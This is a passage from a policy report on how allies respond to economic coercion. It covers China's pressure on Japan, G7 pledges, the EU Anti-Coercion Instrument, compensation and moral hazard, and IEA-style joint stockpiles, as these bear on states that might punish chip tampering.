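All these figures measure trade, not lost production, so they do not give L, the loss that retaliation would cause if nothing softened it. Stockpiles have delayed the damage. One large Japanese maker of electronic parts told Kyodo that it was using its inventory to keep production going and worried about what would come next. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Japan's yttrium would run out within months, which the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, denied two days later. A government in this position has good reason to deny a shortage, because admitting one would show China that the pressure was working.

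### What Tokyo asked for and what it got

Japan raised the issue at several G7 meetings. On 23 February its trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, joined an online meeting of G7 trade ministers on mineral supply chains, according to METI's *Minister Akazawa Attends the G7 Trade Ministers' Meeting (Online)* (2026). China published its lists of Japanese entities the next day. Global Times' *Takaichi seeks G7 framework to counter China's export curbs* (2026) reported that Takaichi said in June she would propose a joint G7 stockpile of critical minerals at the summit in Évian, France. A joint stockpile would have gone far beyond consultation, but the leaders instead agreed to expand their national stocks and exchange information about them.

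There is no public sign that Japan asked the platform to act. METI promises to work with like-minded countries against coercion, but its plan for the Chinese export controls is to protest to Beijing and raise the matter in WTO committees. It is also considering a formal WTO complaint.

A WTO complaint might help. China withdrew measures against Australian barley and wine after Australia asked for a WTO panel, and METI counts a dispute over Canadian canola as a similar success. But the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases for years, so a losing government can appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely. METI hopes to use an interim arbitration arrangement among some WTO members.

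Among Japan's allies, the United States had the most influence over Beijing. The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026) reported that Tokyo had expected stronger American support and that analysts thought Washington had held back. By the autumn Japan had reportedly asked for American help over yttrium. According to the Kyodo report, the Trump administration has asked China to increase its exports to Japan as well as to the United States, because Japanese and American supply chains are closely linked. This is the most direct help that any G7 member is publicly known to have given. It came from one government, partly in its own interest, and there is no evidence yet that it has worked.

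Germany offered slower help. In October, Takaichi and Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed to cooperate on diversifying mineral supplies, according to Japan Today's *Japan, Germany leaders target closer ties on critical minerals*. No G7 government is known to have taken countermeasures against China for its treatment of Japan, or to have covered any Japanese losses.

The pattern of Chinese exports may help to explain this. German and South Korean buyers were receiving more yttrium oxide while Japanese buyers received almost none, so Germany and South Korea had something to lose by joining the dispute. A Chinese expert quoted in the state newspaper *Global Times* predicted that Japan's hard line would isolate it within the G7, since other members wanted to cooperate with China. A state newspaper would naturally present the dispute this way, but the incentive it describes is real. A state punished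 by a chip governance coalition could try to divide it in the same way, by cutting off one enforcing state and rewarding the rest.

Some Japanese experts now want Japan to be able to respond on its own. At a government panel in August, Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo argued for a legal framework like the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows the EU to impose counter-measures. Another professor, Atsuko Higashino, agreed and complained that the Japanese public takes China's coercion less seriously than experts do, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Experts Call for Measures against Economic Coercion* (2026).

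### Did the commitment become stronger?

In May 2026, G7 trade ministers meeting in Paris wrote that they "stand ready to take actions, where necessary, against economic coercion". The leaders repeated the promise at Évian on 17 June. The promise made headlines, including Jiji Press's *G7 Ready to Take Actions against Economic Coercion*, but the leaders had used exactly the same words at Apulia two years earlier.

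| Occasion | Promised response to coercion | Is the platform named? | Is support for targets promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, May 2023 | It will "fail and face consequences" | Yes | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| Apulia, June 2024 | Attempts "will fail"; leaders "stand ready to take actions, where necessary" | Yes | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| Paris, May 2026 | As at Apulia, but ministers also "seek to deter" | No | No |
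| Évian, June 2026 | As in Paris, but "where necessary in a coordinated manner" | No | No |

The leaders had dropped the word "consequences" by 2024, and they issued no communiqué in 2025. The G7 *Trade Ministers' Communiqué* (2026) and the G7 *Leaders' Declaration on Securing Supply Chains for Critical Minerals* (2026), from Évian, also omit the platform and the promise to support targeted states.

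The 2026 texts, however, describe the threat much more precisely than earlier ones, as arbitrary export restrictions on critical minerals, and at Évian the leaders added "retaliatory measures" and related dual-use items. This closely matches what China was doing to Japan, although, as eNCA's *G7 decries 'economic coercion' in swipe at China* pointed out, the ministers in Paris never mentioned China by name.

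The other change is the phrase "in a coordinated manner". The leaders attached coordination directly to action for the first time in these four texts; at Hiroshima they had only promised to explore it. But the phrase follows "where necessary", so each government can still decide that no coordination is needed.

At Évian the leaders also created the G7 platform for Critical Minerals Cooperation, within a non-binding alliance that is open to other countries. The platform will run emergency exercises, and the leaders want its members to receive early warnings and plan coordinated responses. They also set a target for reducing dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths. These measures are more concrete on minerals than anything in the Hiroshima text, but they would not help a country that had lost its seafood exports or one whose carmakers had run out of Nexperia's transistors.

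On the whole, the G7 now describes the threat more clearly but has hardly strengthened its promise to respond. A state deciding whether to punish chip tampering could expect its allies to consult and probably to issue a statement, but it could not count on either to lower q, the added chance of retaliation. China restricted seafood imports from Japan and mineral exports to Japan after the G7 had promised consequences for this kind of conduct, and Japan's allies are not known to have imposed any.

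### Proposals to repair the platform

Before the Évian summit, several think tanks urged the French presidency to do more. Institut Montaigne in Paris considered the G7 the most promising framework for cooperation on economic security and saw the summit as a chance to begin real coordination.

In *Designing Resilience*, Heidi Crebo-Rediker of the Council on Foreign Relations proposes basing the platform in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries. She thinks efforts so far have been ad hoc and that the platform must move from sharing information to deterring coercion. The OECD has permanent staff who could continue the work when the G7 presidency changes hands. It could also develop common norms and support coordinated responses, and it already has links with many developing countries facing similar pressure.

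Crebo-Rediker also proposes that each member adopt an economic security strategy and align its laws and planned counter-measures with the other members'. This may be the more useful proposal, because governments that had already compared their laws could respond faster than allies could have over Nexperia.

Moving to the OECD would solve the continuity problem, but staff there could not compel governments to act on their findings. The G7 has taken a small step in this direction, since the new minerals platform can draw on OECD data. A permanent office would be most valuable to an enforcing state before it imposes a penalty, when it needs to know which imports the punished state could cut off and how long its own stocks would last. The office would improve the state's estimates of L and s in the rule.

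A second set of proposals is for the Think7 (T7), a network of think tanks that advises the G7. In *Boosting economic security collaboration among G7 economies and like-minded allies*, which CNAS (2026) published on 27 February, Barkin, Bassi and colleagues recommend a contact group that would build on the platform. Members would use it to detect coercion, exchange information, work with companies and plan responses. The paper suggests that a collective response might be a robust deterrent, but it does not specify a trigger, a list of counter-measures or a way to share the costs. It is therefore hard to see what the contact group could do that the platform cannot.

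Another of the paper's seven proposals, an Indo-Pacific pillar or "G7+", is more promising. It would bring Australia and South Korea into the G7's early-warning and information-sharing arrangements. Australia could help replace Chinese minerals, and part of this cooperation has begun with its support for the Évian declaration on minerals. South Korea makes batteries and much of the memory for AI chips, so it would be an obvious member of a chip governance coalition and an obvious target for retaliation. The proposal does not mention Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

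### Could the others proceed without the United States?

All these plans assume that the members trust one another, but the United States, the largest member, has given the others reasons for doubt. Crebo-Rediker writes that the Trump administration treats allies as economic adversaries and uses economic security as leverage in tariff talks. She also says its pursuit of Greenland directly undermined Europe. METI's list of trade disputes for 2026 includes American import restrictions alongside Chinese export controls. US tariffs were one source of tension when G7 finance ministers met in May 2026, according to TRT World's *G7 finance chiefs vow coordinated response to 'heightened risks'* (2026).

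Barkin and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their contact group to coercion "from non-G7 actors". This makes the group easier for Washington to accept, but a member under American pressure could not use it.

Crebo-Rediker answers that American participation would strengthen the platform but that its absence "must not halt" progress. This is convincing for some of the platform's functions. Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom and the EU can warn each other about export restrictions, compare stocks and help a member find new suppliers without American approval, and they could do this outside the G7 if the United States objected. Six countries, two of them outside the G7, set a partial precedent in June 2023 when they issued their own declaration against trade-related coercion, though the United States was one of the six.

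Deterrence would suffer much more, because a threat to restrict trade is weaker without the American market. China let Nexperia's exports resume after a deal with Washington. Japan also turned to Washington when its yttrium ran low, even after months of disappointment with American support. The remaining members could still threaten China together, but each would have to believe that the United States would not make a separate deal and leave it exposed.

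An enforcing state might also need protection from both China and the United States. American officials pressed the Dutch over Nexperia's chief executive months before China retaliated, and they could likewise press a reluctant chip-producing ally to punish tampering. The ally might face American tariffs if it refused and Chinese export bans if it agreed. A platform that dealt only with coercion from outside the G7 could discuss the Chinese bans but not the American tariffs.

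## The EU Anti-Coercion Instrument and the planned solidarity mechanism

The G7 members promised to consult each other and left every further step to national governments. The European Union has gone further for its 27 members with the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since 27 December 2023. The law defines coercion, sets out who decides that it has occurred and lists the possible counter-measures. It is a form of collective retaliation, so its main purpose is to lower q, the added chance of retaliation.

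The EU began discussing an anti-coercion law after the first Trump administration put tariffs on European steel and aluminium and threatened to sanction companies helping to build the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*. China's informal retaliation against Lithuania in 2021 was the immediate trigger.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument provides no fund for companies or states that lose money during a dispute. The European Commission has announced a separate solidarity mechanism to help them.

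### What counts as coercion

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), a country outside the EU engages in economic coercion when it takes or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or abandon a particular act. The measure must also interfere in "legitimate sovereign choices".

An "act" can be a law, a decision or an official statement of position, so a European government could qualify for help after remarks like Takaichi's about Taiwan. A "measure" can be anything a state does or fails to do, provided the EU can attribute it to that state. Both an unannounced customs slowdown and a published export ban can therefore count.

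The regulation contains no numerical threshold. The EU institutions weigh how severe and lasting the measure is, whether it belongs to a pattern, and how far it encroaches on sovereignty. They also consider whether the other country has an internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

If a member state penalised another country for chip tampering, retaliation meant to get the penalty lifted would fit the regulation's definition of economic coercion. But the penalised country would have more than one defence. For example, it could say that it was protecting international peace and security, which the regulation's preamble lists among the legitimate causes. China already defends its export controls on Japan in similar terms.

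The offender could also argue that the penalty broke trade rules. According to the preamble, coercion is unlawful when it forces a state to do something that the law does not require, and a state that has imposed an illegal penalty may well be obliged to lift it. The coalition would have a stronger case if the offender had signed a treaty that allowed the penalty.

### From examination to counter-measures

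The Commission starts a case by examining a foreign measure, on its own initiative or on request. It may take evidence from governments, companies, trade unions and the European Parliament, and should normally finish the examination within four months.

If the Commission concludes that there is coercion, it asks the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, to make a formal finding. This takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts towards neither figure, so it has the same effect as a vote against. The Council can also decide to demand reparation.

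The Commission then tells the other country to stop and offers talks, which may lead to a negotiated settlement, mediation or an international court. If the talks fail within a "reasonable period", the Commission may propose counter-measures, but it must show they are necessary and in the EU's interest. A committee of national representatives votes on the proposal, again by qualified majority. If the committee is deadlocked, the Commission cannot adopt the measures as drafted, but it may amend them or turn to an appeal committee.

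| Stage | Who decides | Vote | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Commission | None | 4 months |
| Finding of coercion | Council | Qualified majority | 8 weeks, or 10 if the Council explains the delay |
| Talks and assessment | Commission | None | 6 months |
| Adoption of counter-measures | Commission and committee | Qualified majority | None |
| Final notice before they apply | Commission | None | 3 months |

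A case that used all of this time would last about 15 months. China took four days to retaliate over Nexperia and agreed to resume exports about four weeks later, so the most acute phase of the dispute ended before a normal examination would have.

These limits are maximums, however, and a determined EU could move much faster. The regulation sets no minimum length for the examination or the Council's deliberations, and the Commission can skip the final warning if it would make the measures less effective.

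If another country has threatened a measure but not yet imposed it, the EU can also complete both votes in advance and adopt counter-measures that apply from the day the threat is carried out. This could help a chip governance coalition that expects retaliation, but only if the retaliating state makes a threat first, and China gave the Netherlands no such warning.

### What the EU can threaten

The regulation lists ten kinds of counter-measures. The EU can raise tariffs, restrict imports and exports, and limit goods in transit. It can exclude suppliers from public contracts or lower the scores of their bids. It can also restrict services, foreign investment, intellectual property rights, and access to European banking and capital markets. Finally, it can restrict permission to sell chemicals and products covered by health rules, such as food. The measures can apply to a whole country or sector,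 or to particular companies with close links to the country's government.

Countermeasures under the Anti-Coercion Instrument must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU. Since that injury includes losses in every member state, the EU could have counted the damage to German carmakers in the Nexperia dispute as well as any Dutch losses. A government willing to accept losses as large as those it causes might still not be deterred.

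The EU's most powerful export restrictions against many countries would probably be on chipmaking machines, but a chip governance coalition might already have stopped selling these as part of the penalty. The EU would then have to respond with tariffs, financial restrictions or other measures that harm more of its own companies.

Before the law existed, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned in *Measured response* that ineffective counter-measures could carry more risks than benefits. In *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, Wolf (2026) finds that the EU still lacks clear guidelines on when and how to apply counter-measures. Wolf recommends a defined set of them, aimed at the coercer's economic weaknesses and coordinated with close trading partners. This would shorten preparation and give a potential coercer a better idea of what to fear.

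The regulation lets the EU coordinate with its partners but does not protect them. If China coerced Japan because both Japan and the EU had punished tampering, the Commission could consult Japan and align the EU's response with Japan's, but it could not impose counter-measures under this law unless China had also coerced the EU or a member state.

### Has the EU used it?

The EU had not used the instrument by 3 February 2026, according to the law firm Houthoff's *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* (2026), and no use has become public since. The EU has had several occasions to consider using it.

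In late 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked American steel tariffs to the EU's digital rules. In *US Coercion and EU Responses*, Schild regards this as coercion and names the Anti-Coercion Instrument as one possible response.

The dispute over Greenland revived discussion of the instrument in early 2026. President Trump threatened an additional 10 per cent tariff on goods from eight European countries. A threat can meet the legal definition of economic coercion if its purpose is to change a government's policy, so the EU could have begun an examination. Trump withdrew the threat, and the German Marshall Fund still described the instrument as untested.

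Trump's withdrawal may not have been a success for deterrence. It came after people in Brussels had begun to discuss counter-measures, but he may have had other reasons, and public discussion of an instrument is much weaker evidence of resolve than a vote to use it. The Nexperia dispute is evidence against a deterrent effect, because the law had been in force for almost two years when China blocked the chips. China may have doubted that the EU would act, or may have expected its own measures to work before the EU could respond.

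### Twenty-seven episodes of coercion

Lukas Schaupp thinks the Council's vote on whether coercion exists is a large part of the problem. In the Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published in November 2026, Schaupp points out that neither the examination nor the finding imposes any economic cost on the other country. But governments have to vote on the finding, so they start to worry about a trade war before anyone has proposed counter-measures. States unaffected by the coercion have little reason to take that risk.

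To examine which member states economic coercion hurts, Schaupp's colleagues Rodman Afshar and Adrian Forest compiled a dataset of 27 publicly documented episodes against EU member states since 2016. They counted both the direct targets and other states that were particularly exposed to the pressure. Even with both groups counted, no episode affected more than seven states, less than half of the 15 needed for a qualified majority. Twelve member states do not appear in the data.

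The affected states could therefore never have carried the vote alone. Even in the broadest episode, the seven affected states would have needed at least eight others. Other states may still vote with them because they expect to be targeted next, because their factories use the same supplies, or because they hope for support in return.

The remaining 15 states have all appeared in at least one episode of coercion, and a majority requires 15 states. They could make a finding without any of the other twelve, but only if all 15 supported the latest victim and together had enough of the population.

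The dataset has other limits. It records which states suffered but not how governments voted, and there are no votes on the instrument to compare it with because the EU has never used it. Publicly documented episodes are also a biased sample, because successful coercion may never become public. A minister might, for example, drop a policy after a private warning from a foreign ambassador. The twelve missing states may therefore include some that yielded quietly as well as some that escaped pressure.

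The number of episodes also depends on the definition of coercion. *Global weaponised trade and economic coercion case studies database* (Toohey and Wagner, 2025) includes cases in which a stakeholder has alleged coercion, without judging whether the measure was lawful. If researchers instead required proof of a government's purpose, they would probably find fewer cases.

Finally, no episode in the data affected more than seven states, so the count evidently leaves out pressure on the EU as a whole. A dispute over EU digital rules, for example, would give every government a direct interest in the vote. The data are most informative about pressure on one state or a small group, which is also how a chip-producing state such as the Netherlands would most likely face retaliation.

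### Should the Commission make the finding?

Schaupp proposes to move the formal finding of coercion from the Council to the Commission, while member states would still vote on counter-measures. Schaupp also proposes published indicators that would oblige the Commission to open an examination when a foreign measure crossed certain limits. The early stages would then resemble an anti-dumping case, in which officials investigate according to fixed rules.

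This would save up to ten weeks and give the targeted state official support without long lobbying. It would also separate the factual judgement of what another country has done from the political choice of how to respond. The European Council on Foreign Relations argued in 2021 that the instrument should make these decisions less political. The regulation treats the role of the Council of the EU as unusual, since its preamble says the role sets no precedent for other laws.

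There are also good reasons to keep the Council's vote. According to the preamble, a finding of coercion can have "significant implications" for relations with the other country. It also leads directly to a public demand that the other government stop, which that government may resent even if no tariffs follow. In November 2026, China threatened to retaliate when the EU was only considering a new defensive tool, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). It is therefore reasonable for governments to worry about retaliation at an early stage.

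When 15 or more governments vote early to declare that coercion has occurred, they also signal to the coercing state that they may well approve counter-measures. If the Commission made the finding alone, the coercing state would have to guess how many governments supported it, and might wait for the committee to vote. If the committee then rejected the counter-measures, the EU would look weaker than if it had never made the finding.

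Schaupp's reform would make it easier to begin a case but help less with deterring coercion, because deterrence depends on the final vote, which would still need a qualified majority. The reform would probably help most when a small state needs official backing in negotiations and nobody yet wants a trade war. A compromise would let the Commission's finding stand unless a qualified majority of states rejected it within a few weeks.

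In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) write that the real constraint is political, and they doubt whether member states can agree to use the existing instrument. A better procedure can reduce the number of times governments have to agree, but they still have to agree once. Schaupp therefore combines the reform with financial solidarity, which would make a yes vote less costly for governments.

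### The proposed "kill switch"

France and Germany have called for a rapid-response measure against countries that use trade as a weapon, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). At their meeting on 15 and 16 October 2026, EU leaders asked the Commission to make better use of its existing trade tools and to urgently add new ones.

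One idea is a "kill switch" that would let the EU impose tariffs or quotas quickly. *Why a 'killer switch' to tackle Europe's trade issues with China* (Eyal, 2026) found no consensus on what it would mean in practice. According to Euronews' *What's in the EU's new China trade package* (2026), as of 8 December 2026 the Commission planned to unveil a version the next day, along with a diversification tool, security rules for connected cars and faster trade defence.

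Schaupp thinks the Anti-Coercion Instrument, with some changes, could do much of what France and Germany want. That seems right for the choice of measures, since the instrument's list already includes tariffs and quotas. A new tool would add the most if it let the EU act before a qualified majority had formed, but that is also the change hesitant governments have most reason to resist.

Any new tool will take time. Zurstrassen and Schaupp warn that the new instruments may not be operational until well into 2027.

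### What is known about the solidarity mechanism

The Commission said it would present a solidarity mechanism in December 2026, alongside a diversification law called DiversifyEU. It had not published a proposal by 8 December. Euronews' summary of the package planned for 9 December does not include the mechanism among the four main elements, so it may come later or as part of another measure.

Accounts differ on who would receive the money. The French edition of Schaupp's paper, the Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique*, describes a mechanism for member states that face economic pressure or trade retaliation. In July, however, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was developing a "solidarity instrument" to support companies. Chen (2026) summarised that report in *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China*, published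 in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

Direct EU payments would probably reach struggling companies faster than money sent through a national treasury, but EU officials would have to judge thousands of individual claims. The EU could instead pay member states on condition that they pass the money on within a fixed time.

It is also unclear which losses would qualify. The tool Bloomberg described would help companies find suppliers outside China and cushion the effects of retaliation. The cost of switching suppliers is fairly easy to document, because a company can show what it paid. Losses from retaliation are harder to measure, because a carmaker that stops production for a month may sell some of the delayed cars later, and an exporter that loses the Chinese market may find other customers.

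When China restricted Australian wine exports, the industry found alternative markets and its sales did not suffer, according to Institut Montaigne's *Europe and economic coercion*. A video by IPAC, an international alliance of legislators, drew more than a million views and helped publicise the industry's situation. A scheme that paid these producers for all their lost Chinese trade would have overcompensated them.

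The funding is also unsettled. According to Chen's summary, the tool would need new money while member states are still negotiating the EU's next multiyear budget. That budget begins in 2028, so a scheme that relied on it alone could not help a state that suffered retaliation in 2027. Governments have previously paid states that imposed sanctions, including after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but they arranged much of that money during the crisis.

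The twelve member states missing from Schaupp's dataset may be reluctant to contribute because they would be paying for insurance they do not expect to need. Richer states might also fear paying for the losses of poorer ones year after year. These states may be more willing to pay if they consider the damage that coercion of another state can do to their own industries. If the EU had been able to help the Netherlands resist Chinese pressure over Nexperia, carmakers elsewhere in Europe might have benefited too, though they would first have needed enough transistors to keep production going.

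Reparation from the coercing state is the one other possible source of money under the existing law. If the EU demands it and the state pays, the Commission may consider passing the money on to the companies that were harmed. But a government that has just restricted trade to get its way is unlikely to pay quickly, if at all. Until the solidarity mechanism exists and has funding, a European state that punishes chip tampering should assume that k, the share of the loss that allies repay, is close to zero.

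### Why cover may encourage dependence

Compensation can worsen companies' dependence on a single supplier because of what economists call moral hazard. A company that expects the EU to cover its losses has less reason to reduce its risk by finding a second supplier.

Suppose a manufacturer buys a mineral from one country, and adding a second supplier would cost an extra 5 million euros a year. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the first country will stop exports, which would cost the manufacturer 80 million euros. The expected loss is 8 million euros a year, so the second supplier is worth paying for if it would prevent the whole loss.

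Now suppose a compensation scheme covers half of any loss. The manufacturer's expected loss falls to 4 million a year, which is less than the cost of the second supplier, so it remains dependent. Europe's expected loss is still 8 million a year, but taxpayers bear half of it. The punished state keeps its ability to cause the damage and may be more inclined to use it.

Companies may depend too much on one country even when nobody has promised to compensate them for losses. Nexperia's customers held only small stocks of its chips, although no compensation scheme existed. When a company weighs the cost of a second supplier, it considers its own potential losses but tends to ignore those of its customers. Compensation would make this problem worse, but refusing it would not solve the problem.

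### Ways to limit moral hazard

The simplest remedy is to leave companies with more of the risk. If the scheme in the example covered only 30 per cent, the manufacturer's own expected loss would be 5.6 million a year, and it would again choose the second supplier. Insurers use deductibles for the same reason. But a low rate of cover would do little to persuade a government to punish tampering, since its companies would still bear most of any loss from retaliation.

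It may be better for a scheme to repay most of a company's losses only if the company had diversified as far as it reasonably could, and to pay other companies little or nothing. This would also make the scheme cheaper, because companies with several suppliers lose less when one stops delivering.

DiversifyEU could provide the necessary standard. Bermingham (2026) reported in *EU needs a 'dedicated instrument' to unwind China dependencies, trade chief says* that the EU may force companies to diversify their suppliers. An opinion article published by PubAffairs Bruxelles describes a possible rule requiring companies in key sectors to buy critical components from at least three suppliers. Zurstrassen and Schaupp suggest that detailed customs categories would let the EU target specific products, using objective criteria such as import concentration and security risk. They mention ingredients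 for medicines and older types of semiconductors, which include Nexperia's chips.

European companies worry about the cost and which sectors the EU will choose, according to Euronews' *EU's push to reduce reliance on China could come at a price* (2026). Global Times' *EU's reported China deterrence plans risk hurting competitiveness* (2026) quotes Luisa Santos of the business association BusinessEurope, who says companies are already doing all they can to keep their costs down. Some minerals may also have fewer than three suppliers. A fair standard would have to excuse companies that tried and failed to find enough suppliers, or accept a large stockpile in place of another supplier.

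China could also punish companies for diversifying. According to the article published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, Chinese regulations introduced in April 2026 could allow Beijing to sanction companies with business in China for complying with the European rule. Companies would then face retaliation for taking precautions meant to protect them from it, and the solidarity mechanism might have to cover those losses too.

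Another remedy is to subsidise diversification before a crisis, which was one purpose of the tool that Bloomberg described. In the example with 50 per cent cover, a subsidy of only slightly more than 1 million euros a year would make the second supplier worthwhile for the manufacturer. Taxpayers would save the 4 million a year they could otherwise expect to pay in compensation. In practice, the EU would also subsidise some companies that would have diversified anyway.

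Governments, too, may take more risks if others will pay. A chip governance coalition is partly meant to encourage this, but the other members would hardly want to insure every confrontation that one government chose to start. Karremans told no European government before he intervened at Nexperia, and his counterparts might well have refused to repay losses from a decision they had no say in. A coalition could avoid this dispute by covering only penalties that follow a joint finding of tampering, but a member that acted sooner in an emergency would then bear its own losses.

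## Joint stockpiles: from oil in 1974 to critical minerals in 2026

A stockpile can keep a company's factory running, while compensation arrives only after the company has lost money. Oil-importing countries agreed on joint reserves in 1974, the year after an oil embargo. They settled how much oil each would store, when an emergency would begin and how they would share the remaining supply. These duties were much stricter than anything in the G7's Évian plan for critical minerals.

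### The oil-sharing rules of 1974

Sixteen countries, including the United States, Japan and West Germany, concluded the oil treaty in Paris on 18 November 1974. It set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run the system. The rules below come from the original text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1977).

Each member had to hold enough emergency reserves to last 60 days without net oil imports, and members were to raise this to 90 days. Spare production capacity and the ability to switch to other fuels could count towards the requirement. Each member also had to keep a plan ready for cutting its oil consumption.

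An emergency begins when the group loses, or can expect to lose, oil equal to at least 7 per cent of its normal consumption. Every member must then consume 7 per cent less. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the cut rises to 10 per cent. Members cover the rest of the shortfall from their reserves, in proportion to the reserves each must hold, and share the oil that still arrives.

Suppose a group has two members, A and B. Each normally uses 100 barrels a day, imports all of it and must hold the same amount in reserve. An embargo then reduces A's imports to 80 barrels, so the group loses 10 per cent of its supply. Both must cut consumption to 93 barrels. Together they may use 186 barrels but receive only 180, so each takes 3 from its reserves. Each is then entitled to 90 imported barrels. B, which still receives 100, must pass 10 to A. Both countries end up with 93 barrels a day, although the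 embargo was aimed only at A.

A pays for this oil at a price that the agreement ties to comparable commercial deals. In the rule for deciding whether to punish, oil sharing therefore raises s, the share of the loss that stocks prevent, but leaves k, the share that allies repay, at zero.

Another rule protects a member that loses much of its supply even when the group as a whole has lost very little. If the loss exceeds 7 per cent of the member's consumption, it bears the first 7 per cent and the others make up the rest. Suppose a country uses 100 barrels a day, its group uses 1,000 in total, and the country loses 20. It would bear 7 and receive 13 from the others, or about 1.4 per cent of their own consumption. They could supply this oil by using reserves or by reducing demand. A small chip-producing state would want much the same promise for minerals.

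### A trigger that is hard to block

The IEA's staff decide whether supply has fallen far enough to trigger emergency measures. A committee of members then checks the figures and reports to the governing board. The measures take effect unless a special majority of the board votes within 48 hours to stop or change them. The process should take roughly three weeks from the first finding to action.

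One hesitant member has much less power over the oil system than over the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, under which governments need a large majority to act and a case can last 15 months. An oil exporter would therefore gain little by pressuring a single government.

The trigger also depends only on quantities, so nobody has to prove that the exporter meant to coerce anyone. It applies whether the exporter blames safety, war or a technical fault. A mineral scheme with a similar trigger could avoid much of the argument over motives that China's seafood ban caused. But the IEA's staff would need reliable trade figures, and companies often keep their mineral purchases and stocks confidential.

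### How members have used their oil reserves

IEA members have acted together six times, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and in 2026, according to the IEA (2026). They released 183 million barrels of oil after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 (Bloomberg, *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves*, 2026).

The sixth action followed the war in Iran, which nearly halted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. On 11 March 2026 all 32 IEA members agreed to offer 400 million barrels, the largest release in the agency's history. Members in Asia and Oceania could supply their share at once, while those in Europe and the Americas planned to start at the end of the month. By 15 March members had made the following commitments, in millions of barrels.

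| Region | Government stocks | Stocks that companies must hold | Other | Refined products as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 172.2 | – | 23.6 | 0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 66.8 | 41.8 | – | 40% |
| Europe | 32.7 | 74.8 | – | 68% |
| All members | 271.7 | 116.6 | 23.6 | 28% |

Seven months later they had released about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), or an average of about 1.5 million a day. Around 100 million more were still to come, because some countries had decided to release more than they first pledged.

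Members' governments still held around 1.1 billion barrels in October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026), but some fuels had become very scarce. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported that the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and that diesel prices had reached records in many markets. The IEA asked members to give priority to diesel, and the remaining releases were to include more than 20 million barrels of it. The Americas had offered only crude oil, which does little to relieve a diesel shortage if refineries cannot process it.

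In all these actions members put oil on the market, rather than using the mandatory sharing system of 1974. US oil companies at first had protection from antitrust law only when they helped with that system. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), Washington widened this protection to match then-current American and IEA policy, which suggests that by then governments no longer expected to rely on allocation alone. However, Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the treaty text as amended in 2022, still has chapters on stocks, demand cuts and allocation.

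Releasing oil to the market works because oil is easy to trade. Extra barrels in one region lower prices elsewhere, and ships can change course. A release would do less for a country that an exporter had singled out if other buyers could outbid it for the extra oil. The allocation rule was meant for that case, which is the one most like retaliation against a state that enforces chip rules.

### China's mineral controls from 2023 to 2025

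China has much more control over some minerals than any single oil exporter had over oil. In *Beijing's critical raw material weapon*, a paper for the EU Institute for Security Studies, Teer (2026) reports that China does at least 70 per cent of the world's mining or refining for half of the 34 materials the EU considers critical. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the main bottleneck is now in refining and processing, where China has up to 90 per cent of world capacity. A country with its own mines may therefore still depend on China for usable metal.

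In 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in specialised chips and optical equipment. It later extended the requirement to materials such as graphite, antimony and tungsten. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Industries outside China were soon paying twice as much for gallium as their Chinese competitors, according to a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS (2025).

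Teer finds that China responded with controls on more materials whenever the United States imposed tariffs or expanded its licence requirements for semiconductor technology. Cutting off a state's chip supply as a penalty for tampering would resemble the American measures, so q, the added chance of retaliation, may be high for a state that joins a chip governance coalition.

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, most of them heavy ones such as dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports stopped almost entirely that month. In *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, a September report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Teer (2026) describes the controls as a response both to President Trump's new tariffs and to an American push for tighter limits on ASML's exports of chipmaking machines. The controls caught American and European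 governments unprepared.

China's quarrel was with Washington, but it cut supply to almost every country. The earlier paper suggests it did so because countries that kept buying normally could have passed materials and magnets on to American arms makers. Allies who promise to share their stocks with a victim may therefore give the coercing state a reason to cut them all off.

On 9 October China announced broader controls, which added five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), some battery materials and industrial diamonds. The controls also covered trade between other countries. For example, a German firm shipping a component to Ukraine could have needed a Chinese licence if the part contained even a trace of Chinese rare earths.

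### What the truce paused

Under the one-year truce between Trump and Xi, China postponed the October controls and suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The April licensing requirements stayed in force, as did the older ones on gallium, germanium and seven other materials.

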